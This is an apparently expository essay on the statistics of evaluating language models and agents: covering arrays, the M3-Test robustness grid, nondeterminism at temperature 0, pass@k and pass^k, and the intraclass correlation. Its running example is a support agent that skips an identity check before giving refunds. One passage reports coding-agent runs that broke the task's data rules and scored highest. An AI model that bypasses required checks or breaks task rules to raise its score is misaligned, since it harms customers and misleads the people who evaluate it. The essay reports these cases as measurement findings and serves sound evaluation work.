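The historical evidence has a weakness that is hard to remove. Only 109 of the 342 recalls of software-controlled devices contained enough detail to count the conditions behind the failure. The records also include only failures that somebody noticed and managed to explain. A failure that needs eight conditions at once occurs less often and is harder to diagnose, so it is less likely to be recorded. Kuhn, in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, calls the data "certainly not conclusive".

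### Whether the premise holds for language models

Qin and colleagues note that researchers have begun to use the method on large language models. However, Kuhn and colleagues limited their argument to software whose behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events and whose inputs have a small set of discrete values. A customer-support agent that holds a conversation and reads free text meets neither condition.

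One test of the two bad settings is enough to reveal the microwave's fault, because it fails every time. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) warn in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* that running each combination once may be inadequate for machine-learning models, because their faults may not recur. If a pair of factors causes an unchecked refund in 5% of trials, a single trial has a 5% chance of finding it and ten trials have a 40% chance, yet the pair counts as covered in both cases. If the agent skips the check in half of all trials whatever the combination, nearly every cell will show a failure, so the company has to compare failure rates. Some cells will then look unusually bad by chance.

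The factors themselves are a deeper problem. Testers of ordinary software divide a large range of values into classes and assume that the program treats all values in a class alike. That assumption doesn't hold for paraphrases, because one may drop the word "urgent" while another keeps it, and the agent may react to that word. Each conversation also has many features that the company never listed, such as its length or whether the customer quotes an order number. A failure that appears to involve two listed factors may therefore depend on five or six features of the text.

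Cody and colleagues trained a neural network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors, including which digit it showed and how dense the ink was, and separated out the test images with a pair of factor levels that had never occurred together in training. At a rotation of 45 degrees, the network was right on 18% of those images and 49% of the others, so coverage of pairs was clearly related to accuracy. But in early experiments that left out one factor, derived from a second neural network's compressed version of each image, they found no correlation between coverage and error. Coverage of pairs was therefore useful only with the right factors, which an evaluator testing a language model rarely knows.

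In *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) used covering arrays to test a simulated self-driving car. They point out that a fault may appear only when more factors combine than the array covers, so testers usually use arrays alongside other methods, such as random testing.

Average accuracy may be easier to predict than individual failures. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) tested image and text classifiers with one or two changes to the input at a time, such as blur and brightness, and trained a statistical model on the results to predict accuracy under three or four changes. If the changes acted independently, accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% under three separate changes would multiply to about 50% under all three (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7). The method also allows for dependence between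 changes. Its error in aggregate accuracy was below 7%, and it needed 60–80% fewer model calls than running every combination. On these five classification tasks, testing one or two changes at a time provided most of the information needed to predict average accuracy, but individual inputs can still fail in unpredicted ways when the predicted average is right.

### M3-Test

Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, measured how many such failures a design misses when it tests only some of the combinations. They ran a complete grid of combinations on models that answer questions about pictures, so they could use the results to count the failures any smaller design would have missed.

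The experiment used 1,500 questions from three public collections, each with a picture. Each picture was altered in five ways (blur, noise, JPEG compression, and changes of brightness or contrast) at four strengths, giving 20 altered versions. The wording of each question was also altered in five ways (typing errors, letters replaced by neighbours on the keyboard, scanning errors such as "3" for "e", irregular spacing and punctuation, and random capitals) at four strengths. Pairing every altered picture with every altered wording gives 400 joint tests. With the 40 single changes and the original, each question has 441 versions. Four models answered every version, giving about 2.6 million responses.

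Wan and Wang then looked at questions that a model had answered correctly in the original version and under all 40 single changes:

| Model | Questions that passed all single tests | Failed at least one joint test | Share of joint tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 61% | 1.05% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 550 | 21% | 0.30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 29% | 0.51% |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 26% | 0.42% |

The last two columns are consistent because the failures are spread across many questions. Qwen2.5-VL failed 1,111 of 216,000 joint tests, and those failures came from 155 different questions, about seven for each. In one case, the model correctly answered "Black" when only the picture was slightly blurred and when only the question contained scanning errors, but answered "Brown" when both happened together. The model is 99.5% robust on these questions on average, but an evaluator who wanted to keep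 only the questions that were safe under every combination would have to exclude more than a quarter of them.

Testing the worst conditions, with both changes at maximum strength, still left some failures undetected. Among questions that also passed all 25 of these joint tests, 14% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11% for Qwen3-VL failed elsewhere in the grid.

Wan and Wang next compared ways of choosing 25 joint tests per question. The figures are the shares of vulnerable questions in which each method found at least one failure:

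| Method | BLIP-2 | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 46% | 40% | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 51% | 55% | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 61% | 68% | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from the other three models | 66% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

Covering arrays did better than random choice but worse than trying the strongest changes first. These results also test the premise that failures involve few factors. The arrays treated the kind and strength of each change as four factors. If two levels were enough to cause a failure, such as blur together with neighbouring-key errors regardless of their strength, every pairwise array would find it. Wan and Wang built 64 arrays, and the least successful found failures in only 41% of the vulnerable questions for Qwen2.5-VL and 47% for Qwen3-VL. So in more than half of the vulnerable questions, no pair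 of levels was enough to cause a failure.

Features outside the four listed factors probably explain part of this. Wan and Wang generated each strength separately, so a typing error at strength 3 may hit a different word from one at strength 4. Changing the strength can therefore also change which letters are altered, and no array over the four factors can cover that systematically.

The learned order ranks the 400 joint tests by how often the other models failed them, using only pictures that were not part of the test. It beat the strongest-first rule by about 15 points for Qwen2.5-VL, with a 95% interval of 8 to 22, and by about 13 points for Qwen3-VL, with an interval of 7 to 18. The gain for BLIP-2 could be due to chance. Each Qwen model's order was based partly on the other Qwen model's failures, which may have helped, but the method worked nearly as well for LLaVA, which has no closely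 related model in the study.

The company could do the same by trying a new version of its agent first on the cells where earlier versions failed most. This takes few calls only if the earlier results already exist. Wan and Wang calculate that collecting such results from the other three models would take between 327,000 and 420,000 calls, compared with 10,000 to 13,000 for testing a new model on 300 questions.

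The study's decoding method limits what it shows about today's agents. Wan and Wang ran all four models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, so they could treat each cell as a pass or a fail after one trial. When they reran the two Qwen models' failures, about 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of comparable passes turned into failures. Noise therefore explains little of their result, but it could explain far more with a model that picks its words partly at random. If such a model had a 0.1% chance of failing each joint test, whatever the changes, it would fail at least one of the 400 on 33% of questions. That exceeds the study's 26–29%, even though no combination would be especially dangerous. Distinguishing random failures from dangerous combinations would take repeated trials, and ten per cell would mean 26 million responses.

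The models are also small, with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, and they gave short answers to single questions. Wan and Wang acknowledge that larger models may give different fractions. A stronger model might handle typing errors that confused these four, while two small disturbances have many more chances to combine when an agent takes dozens of steps. The grading also adds some uncertainty, because a small Qwen model judged most of the answers that did not exactly match a reference. When Wan and Wang reviewed 71 failures, chosen because each was the only evidence against its question, they confirmed 57 as failures.

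## Why identical trials give different results

Wan and Wang could run each of their cells once because about nine in ten failures recurred under greedy decoding. Agents in ordinary use are less stable. If the company runs the same conversation ten times with policy A and the agent skips the identity check in four of those runs, the difference may come from how the model selects words, rounding errors in the hardware, the agent's tools or the grader.

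### Random choice of words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the leading tokens. If token i has the score z_i, its probability at temperature T is

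p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose that at temperature 1 the agent has a 60% chance of starting its reply with a word that leads to a request for identification, and a 40% chance of starting with one that leads straight to a refund. At temperature 0.5 the chances become 69% and 31%, and at 0.2 they become 88% and 12%. As the temperature approaches zero, the most likely token's probability approaches 100%. Software therefore treats "temperature 0" as an instruction to pick the most likely token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

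### Why temperature 0 is not deterministic in practice

Greedy decoding should give the same reply every time. It often doesn't, because the scores themselves change slightly from run to run.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change a total. BF16, a 16-bit format that many language models run in, can represent 1 and about 1.0078 but nothing in between. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the sum rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 still leaves it at 1. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same total.

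The order of additions depends partly on how many requests the server is handling. A provider processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the software can split up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. The company's agent may therefore answer differently because other customers are using the same server. In a 2025 article quoted by Willison (2025), Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab argue that changes in batch size are the main reason hosted models give varying results. They dispute the common explanation that the variation comes from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, because a model's computation usually contains none of the operations that this would affect.

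A rounding error changes the reply only if two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the token "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another run "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The two replies differed from that point on.

To measure the effect on scores, Yuan and colleagues ran four small open models at temperature 0 on 12 hardware setups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, the accuracy of one reasoning model in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the 12 setups, or nearly three problems, and the other's had a standard deviation of 4.6 points. In FP32 both standard deviations were zero. The two models that don't reason at length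 varied by less than 2 points in BF16, and so did the reasoning models on a larger set of 500 problems. These setups differ more than repeated trials on one server do, so the 9-point figure is closer to the difference that two laboratories might find between their results than to the noise between one laboratory's repetitions.

Evaluators who run their own models can remove most of this variation. Yuan and colleagues offer software that stores a model in 16 bits but calculates in 32 bits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by He and Thinking Machines Lab, came with code that keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that this code slows the model's matrix multiplications by about 20% and works only within one type of GPU. The 2026 paper's own method works across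 GPU types. A company that buys access to a hosted model cannot choose how the provider runs it.

Temperature 0 also makes it harder to tell what repeated trials measure. When the server is quiet, ten trials may all run under the same conditions and give identical replies. An hour later, under a heavier load, ten more trials might all give a different reply. The ten matching results from the quiet hour would therefore provide little more evidence than a single trial, even though they would look like strong evidence.

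### Tools, environments and graders

An agent's results also depend on systems outside the model. Suppose the company's order database takes four seconds to answer at busy times and the agent's software times out after three. The agent then gets the customer's record in some trials and an error message in others, so it faces a different decision. Search results and the current time change between trials too. If a second language model plays the customer, its words vary as much as the agent's.

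Graders differ in how much noise they add. A database query that looks for a completed refund returns the same verdict each time it checks the same records, but a judge model may give different verdicts on the same transcript. Suppose a judge randomly misgrades 5% of the trials where the agent skipped the identity check and 5% of those where it didn't. An agent that never skips the check will appear to skip it in 5% of trials, and one that skips it in 30% will appear to skip it in 32% (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05). The company can measure this noise by grading its stored transcripts a second time, since any change in the verdicts then comes from the judge. Replacing the judge with a different model is a separate problem, because it can shift all the verdicts in the same direction.

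### How a small difference grows

A model generates each token based on the tokens before it, so one changed token alters the probabilities of everything after it. In an agent, the changed text can also lead to a different tool call, which returns different information.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of a coding agent at temperature 0. The agent had to add a feature to the Paginator class in Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens were identical. From token 94, the agent wrote in one run that it would search for the class, and in the other that it would check the source code. In the first run, it then searched a single file whose location it had assumed, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

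Long runs give such splits many chances to occur. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing, a reply of 100 tokens would stay unchanged 90% of the time, one of 1,000 tokens 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. For one agent in the study, half of the pairs of runs that differed had split by token 5 at temperature 1, and by token 56 at temperature 0. Runs in the study averaged about 31 tool calls, so even at temperature 0 nearly all of the work came after the split.

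Many differences between trials don't change the result. Two replies can use different words and both ask for identification, and an agent that tests its own code may notice a mistake and fix it. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more, which is plausible, but they don't report a comparison of short and long tasks. The variance of a single pass-or-fail trial also can't exceed 0.25, however much the transcripts differ.

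### Sixty thousand runs of coding agents

The same study is the most thorough measurement of this variation on a standard benchmark. Bjarnason and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real software problems and automated tests that check whether the agent's repair works. They combined three open models with two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two temperatures (zero and the one each model's developers recommend). They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on all 500 tasks, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 10 × 500 = 60,000 trials.

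The table gives the mean percentage of tasks solved and the standard deviation between the ten runs.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Result at that temperature | Result at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
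| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. For example, Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym scored from 21.4% to 26.4% at its recommended temperature. The standard deviation is more useful than this gap, which grows with the number of runs. Ten draws from a normal distribution typically span about three standard deviations, and the gaps here were roughly that size.

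Many published scores come from one run per task. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a team that reran an unchanged agent would see its score rise by 2 points or more about one time in six.

The spread at temperature 0 was larger in four of the six pairings and the same in the other two. These results make it unlikely that temperature 0 removes most of the noise, but they don't establish that it makes scores noisier, because ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation (for the figure of 1.2, the 95% interval is about 0.8 to 2.2). The variation appeared both in the two models that the researchers ran on their own machines and in Devstral-2, which they accessed through its developer's servers.

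If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, scores from repeated runs of DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym would have a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The observed standard deviation is only 1.5 points, because the agent solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. The mean score doesn't show how many tasks are of each kind.

### Pass@k and pass^k

Two versions of the company's agent could both have a pass rate of 50%, where a pass means checking the customer's identity. The first always checks in six of the 12 conversations and never does in the other six. The second checks in half the trials of every conversation.

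Two other measures separate them. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials of a scenario passes, and pass^k is the chance that all k pass. Evaluators average each measure over the scenarios.

| Version | Pass rate | Pass^5 | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always checks in half the conversations | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Checks half the time in every conversation | 50% | 3% | 97% |

The figures for the second version are 0.5⁵ and 1 − 0.5⁵. Running each conversation once can't distinguish the two versions, since both pass about six out of 12. Running each one a second time very probably can, because the first version repeats all 12 results exactly, while the second has a 1 in 4,096 chance of doing so. The company needs to know which version it has because the remedies differ. An engineer can read the first version's six failing conversations and look for a common cause. The second version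 can fail in any conversation, so a rule in the payment software that blocks any refund made without a check would probably work better.

To estimate the two measures, suppose a scenario has R trials, of which c pass:

pass@k = 1 − C(R − c, k) / C(R, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(R, k)

C(R, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of R. With 7 passes in 10 trials, there are 120 ways to choose three trials. All three pass in 35 of them, and all three fail in one. Pass^3 is therefore 35/120, or 29%, and pass@3 is 119/120, or 99%. Both formulas require R to be at least k.

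Cubing the observed 70% would give 34% for pass^3, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average. For example, with two trials and a true pass rate of 50%, the true pass^2 is 25%. The formula gives 100% if both trials pass, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0% otherwise, so it averages 25%. Squaring the observed rate gives the same results except when only one trial passes, which happens half the time. It then gives 25% instead of 0%, which raises its average to 37.5%.

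Raising a whole suite's mean pass rate to a power is a much worse mistake. For DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, Bjarnason and colleagues found a pass rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had a 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 would be 0.5%. The real agent falls between the two imaginary versions above. It reliably solves some tasks and reliably fails others, but many depend on luck. Allowing five attempts instead of one helped Devstral-2 with R2E-Gym the most, raising the share of solved tasks by 24.9 percentage points at temperature 0, where retrying would have gained nothing if the runs were deterministic.

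*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) advises evaluators to choose the measure whose definition of failure best matches what failure means in real use. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test five attempts and keep one that works. A company protecting its chat agent from thieves should look at pass^k, because a thief can open five chats and needs only one to succeed.

### Why some suites are more stable than others

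The chance that five trials of a task agree is pass^5, the share of tasks that pass all five times, plus the share that fail all five times. It is about 63% (15.5% + 47.1%) for DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym and about 73% for Devstral-2 with nano-agent.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) report more agreement between repeated runs in *CONTRACTBENCH*. Their benchmark has 33 tasks in which an agent must reuse something a tool gave it, such as a download link that soon expires or a long code that it must copy exactly. They tested models at temperature 0, usually three times per task, and every run gave the same result in 86.6% of 733 model-task pairs. Much of this stability comes from the benchmark's design, which uses a simulated clock so that a slow network can't make a link expire, fixes every random element in the tasks with seeds, and grades the results with a program.

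Agreement over three runs is also easy to achieve. An agent that fails a task 10% of the time will give three matching results 73% of the time. Tasks far beyond a model's ability also count as stable, so DeepSeek-R1 was perfectly consistent because it failed all 99 of its trials. Most of the disagreement came from eight tasks, several of which involve tight time limits or rules about when to retry.

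Stability also differed greatly between models. In the published pass rates, Gemini 2.5 Pro's three runs gave different results on 15 of the 33 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6's on only one. Overall ability doesn't explain this, because GPT-5.1 scored nearly the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro but its results varied on only five tasks. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the noise measured for one model applies to another.

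A small suite's score can vary between runs even when most of its tasks give consistent results. If 13.4% of 33 tasks split two to one over three runs, about 4.4 tasks have mixed results, each with an estimated variance of 1/3. The number of passes in a single run then has a standard deviation of about 1.2, or 3.7 points on the suite's score. The coding agents in the larger study were less consistent on individual tasks, but their scores varied by only about 1.5 points because each score averaged 500 tasks.

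In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka repeated a single task many times. A coding agent had to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. The researchers scored the improved program by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one, on a million flights the agent never saw. They tested three agents on two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times.

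The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the averages of the best and worst pairings. In comparisons of two agents on the same model, using the average of three runs for each, the worse agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Grading contributed almost nothing to this variation, since scoring noise was about twenty times smaller than the differences between runs. The hosted models may have contributed, because their provider could change the software or the load at any time. The study used only one task, so it's unclear whether these agents would be as hard to rank on a broad suite.

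Part of the contrast with ContractBench comes from scoring runs on a continuous scale rather than as pass or fail. Apart from ten runs that broke the task's rules about data, all 302 runs improved on the original program, the weakest by only 0.0007. If any improvement had counted as a pass, all 302 would have passed and the agents would have looked perfectly consistent.

The ten rule-breaking runs included the seven highest scores in the study, so a team that kept the best of several attempts on score alone would often have picked a program that broke the rules. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka rejected those runs first, keeping the best of three attempts raised the median AUC by 0.0081.

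### Lowering the temperature to reduce noise

Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the variation between trials but doesn't eliminate it. Miller advises against testing at temperature 0 unless evaluators want to study the model at that setting.

His first example is a set of true-or-false questions that a model answers with a single token. At temperature 1, the probability of a correct answer varies evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, which gives a variance between questions of 1/12. Random sampling adds an average variance of 1/6 within each question, so a single answer has a total variance of 1/4. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every probability above one half becomes 1 and every probability below it becomes 0. The variance within questions disappears, but the variance between them triples to 1/4, so the total variance of a single answer is still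 1/4.

The two temperatures give different results when the evaluator repeats the questions. At temperature 1, ten repetitions cut the variance within questions from 1/6 to 1/60, which leaves a total variance of 1/10. At temperature 0, the total stays at 1/4 however often the evaluator repeats the questions. With 12 questions drawn at random from a larger set, the standard error of the mean is about 9 points at temperature 1 with ten repetitions and 14 points at temperature 0.

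Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. In Miller's second example, the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. The average rises from 2/3 at temperature 1 to 3/4 at temperature 0, because three quarters of the questions have a chance above 1/2. The variance between questions rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16.

Temperature 0 rounds each chance up or down only when the answer is one token long. In a longer reply, taking the most likely token at each step doesn't necessarily lead to the most likely final answer, so the effect of temperature 0 is hard to predict. It lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points with one scaffold and 15 with the other, and made no clear difference to Devstral-2's score.

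In a safety test, the error could be serious. Suppose that at its normal temperature the company's agent skips the identity check in 30% of trials of some conversation, always because it began with an unlikely sentence. At temperature 0 the agent might never begin that way, and the company would record a rate near zero for a fault that affects three in ten real customers with that request. Temperature is one of the settings that define a policy, so the company should test its agent at the temperature it will use with customers, and it still needs repetitions if that temperature is 0.

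## How much precision repetition can add

If the company runs one conversation a thousand times, it learns very precisely how often policy A skips the identity check in that conversation. With enough repetitions, it can make the result for each of its 12 conversations as precise as it likes, but it will still have only 12 conversations, and how much that matters depends on the target.

### One score, two targets

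Suppose policy A gives an unchecked refund in 300 of its 600 trials. The company can read the 50% as policy A's rate on these 12 conversations, or as its rate on all the refund requests they represent. The best estimate is 50% either way, but the uncertainty is very different. NIST calls these two kinds of accuracy "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy", and its *New Report* points out that two models can differ significantly in the first but not in the second.

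Ye (2026) argues in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* that the fixed set is the right target when an evaluator reports results on a published benchmark, compares two models on the same problems or audits a fixed collection of test questions. Anyone who repeated the evaluation would use the same problems, so differences in their difficulty are not a source of error. In Ye's extreme example, a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half, so it scores 50% every time, with no sampling error.

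Some evaluators treat their questions as fixed. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper from the MathArena platform for testing language models on mathematics, does this to check its confidence intervals. It keeps each benchmark fixed, simulates 1,000 new evaluations with four runs per question, and counts how often the interval contains the true value. The company can likewise treat its 12 conversations as fixed if it only wants to know whether yesterday's change to the instructions made policy A worse on them.

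The case for the wider population is that people rarely care about the particular questions in a test. Miller treats questions as a random draw from a large unseen population because he wants to measure the skill behind the score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, accepts treating the questions as fixed only in special cases, such as a driving theory test with published questions, or a famous open problem whose solution is valuable in itself. In Wang's example, model A always gets the same 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, and model B always gets the same 52 right. Model B is certainly better on these questions, but either model's score would typically vary by about five questions across other, equally good sets of 100, so a lead of two is weak evidence that B is better in general. Ye accepts that broad claims, such as that a training method narrows the range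 of problems a model can solve, are usually about a population.

A serious objection to the population reading is that evaluators seldom draw their scenarios at random. *GYROval* (2026), which tests language models for cultural values, acknowledges that its intervals assume its 225 short scenarios are a representative sample of a broader domain.

If that assumption is wrong, a larger sample doesn't help. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment in which responses that people had rejected were about twice as likely to enter the sample as the others, but the sample was analysed as if it were random. The result was biased, and nobody could have detected the bias from the sampled responses alone. The company would have the same problem if an engineer looking for problems were twice as likely to choose a failing conversation as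 any other. A true failure rate of 30% would then appear as about 46% (0.6/1.3), and choosing more conversations in the same way would make the company more confident in the wrong figure.

When the scenarios are not a random sample, the population interval is still useful as a rough estimate of how much the score would change if the same engineer wrote another 12 conversations in the same way. It doesn't show how far that engineer's conversations differ from those of real customers. Drawing the 12 at random from last year's refund requests would remove most of this problem, though next year's customers may still behave differently.

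### The variance of a repeated score

Let p_i be policy A's true rate in conversation i. The variance of these rates across conversations is the between-scenario variance, σ_b². Within conversation i, single trials vary by chance with variance p_i(1 − p_i), and the average of this variance over the conversations is the within-scenario variance, σ_w².

The mean of R trials of one conversation misses p_i by chance, with an average variance of σ_w²/R. If the conversation is itself a random draw from a population, p_i also varies, which adds σ_b². One conversation's mean therefore has a variance of σ_b² + σ_w²/R around the population's rate. Averaging over N independently drawn conversations divides this by N:

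Variance for the population = (σ_b² + σ_w²/R) / N

If the target is the fixed suite, the p_i are constants and σ_b² drops out:

Variance for the fixed suite = σ_w² / (NR)

Enough repetition makes the error for the fixed suite as small as the company wants, because R divides the whole expression in that formula. In the formula for the population, R divides only σ_w², so the variance can't fall below σ_b²/N however large R becomes. Only more conversations can lower that limit.

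For a numerical example, suppose policy A's overall rate is 50%, with σ_b² = 0.075 and σ_w² = 0.175. The conversations' true rates then have a standard deviation of about 27 points. For now, treat the five wordings as interchangeable, so that each conversation has 50 repetitions in the company's plan. The table gives the 95% margins, which are 1.96 standard errors, in percentage points:

| Trials per conversation | Total trials | Margin for all similar customers | Margin for these 12 conversations |
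|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 28.3 | 23.7 |
| 5 | 60 | 18.8 | 10.6 |
| 10 | 120 | 17.2 | 7.5 |
| 50 | 600 | 15.9 | 3.3 |
| 500 | 6,000 | 15.5 | 1.1 |

The first few repetitions improve precision for both targets. Going from 10 to 50 trials per conversation more than halves the margin for these 12 conversations, but it reduces the margin for customers in general by little more than a point. Another 5,400 trials would reduce the margin for customers in general by less than half a point.

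The two formulas are the extremes of a more general one, which applies when the company draws its N conversations at random from a finite list of M. The general formula multiplies the between-scenario part, σ_b²/N, by 1 − N/M, the same correction as for a random sample of cells. This factor is 0 when the 12 conversations are the whole list and 0.996 when they come from 3,000 past requests.

### The limit in Miller's example

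Miller works out the effect of repetition for a suite like the one in his first temperature example, where the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that σ_b² = 1/12 and σ_w² = 1/6. The variance of the score is then proportional to 1/12 + 1/(6R). Compared with a single run, it is multiplied by

(1 + 2/R) / 3

Two repetitions cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half and six cut it by five ninths. No number of repetitions can cut it by more than two thirds. The width of an interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, so four repetitions make it 29% narrower, and more repetitions can make it at most 42% narrower.

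The same calculation works for any suite. Dividing the variance with one repetition by the variance with unlimited repetitions gives a ceiling:

Variance ceiling = 1 + σ_w²/σ_b²

The ceiling is 3 in Miller's example and about 3.3 in the company's. A ceiling of 1 would mean that repetition is useless for estimating the population's rate. Miller advises increasing R until σ_w²/R is much smaller than σ_b², since further repetitions have little effect after that.

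An evaluator can reach the limit without repetition if the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token and the evaluator can see the token probabilities. The probability of the correct token is then p_i itself. Miller recommends using that probability as the score, which removes σ_w². This doesn't work for an agent that holds a conversation and looks up orders, because no single token decides the outcome.

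### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that lies between scenarios:

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

ρ is also the correlation between two trials of the same conversation. If ρ = 0, every conversation has the same true rate, and repeating a conversation adds as much precision as running a new one. If ρ = 1, each conversation always produces the same result, and repeating it adds no precision.

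For pass-or-fail scores, the total variance is μ(1 − μ), where μ is the overall pass rate. Two suites with the same average score therefore have the same total variance, but they can differ in how much of it comes from differences between questions and how much from repeated attempts at the same question. NIST found an example in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests. Models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent on each question, and their success varied more from question to question. Repetition would therefore add less precision to the score on the table problems than to the score on the arguments.

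The intraclass correlation shows how much an evaluator loses by grouping trials. Write σ² for the total variance, so that σ_b² = ρσ² and σ_w² = (1 − ρ)σ². With m trials of each scenario, the population variance becomes

(σ_b² + σ_w²/m) / N = (σ² / Nm) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The term σ²/Nm is the variance that the same number of independent trials would have. The other term is the design effect, the factor by which grouping raises the variance:

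Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The figures used above for policy A correspond to ρ = 0.3. With 50 trials per conversation, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7. Dividing 600 by 15.7 gives about 38, so policy A's 600 trials estimate its rate among customers about as precisely as 38 trials from different conversations. The 95% margin of error is 16 points, compared with 4 points from the formula for independent trials.

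A correlation of 0.3 is low compared with published measurements. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, whose questions require reasoning and tool use, and from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several documents. These figures come from running agents and other models 64 times on each question. If policy A's correlation were 0.7, its 600 trials would give only as much precision as 17 independent ones, and the margin would be 24 points.

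Mustahsan and colleagues recommend the intraclass correlation as a measure of an agent's consistency, which is risky because it depends as much on the questions as on the agent. On GAIA's hardest questions, GPT-4o with web search had a correlation of 0.30, the lowest they reported, while GPT-5 with web search had 0.63. They concluded that single-run results for GPT-4o were essentially unreliable. But the published figures imply that GPT-4o's results varied less from run to run than GPT-5's, with a within-question variance of about 0.04 compared with 0.09. GPT-4o's correlation was low because it solved only 6.6% of the questions, so its results differed little from one question to another.

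Estimates of ρ from a few trials can also be too high. In the same study, GPT-4o's estimated correlation on the hardest questions fell from 0.43 with two trials per question to 0.30 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues estimated σ_b² from the variance of the questions' average scores, but did not subtract an estimate of σ_w²/R. The subtraction is needed because the expected variance of those averages is σ_b² + σ_w²/R. With only two trials, much of that variance is due to chance.

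### Clustered standard errors

The company can get a correct standard error for the population without knowing ρ by using a clustered standard error, which treats each conversation as one observation and is based on the differences between conversations. Suppose policy A's rates in the 12 conversations, with 50 trials each, are 10, 10, 20, 40, 40, 50, 50, 60, 60, 80, 90 and 90%. Their mean is 50% and their standard deviation is 28 points. Dividing 28 by √12 gives a standard error of 8.1 points, the same result as the calculation with ρ = 0.3.

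This works because the differences between the 12 observed rates already reflect both kinds of variance. The company should also use a multiplier of about 2.2 instead of 1.96, because it estimated the standard deviation from only 12 conversations. That raises the margin from 16 points to 18.

Miller gives a version of the standard error formula for groups of unequal size. The evaluator subtracts the overall mean from every score, adds up the differences within each group and squares each group's total. The evaluator then adds these squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of scores to get the standard error. If the scores in a group tend to fall on the same side of the mean, the differences accumulate and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the differences tend to cancel and the result is close to that of the ordinary formula.

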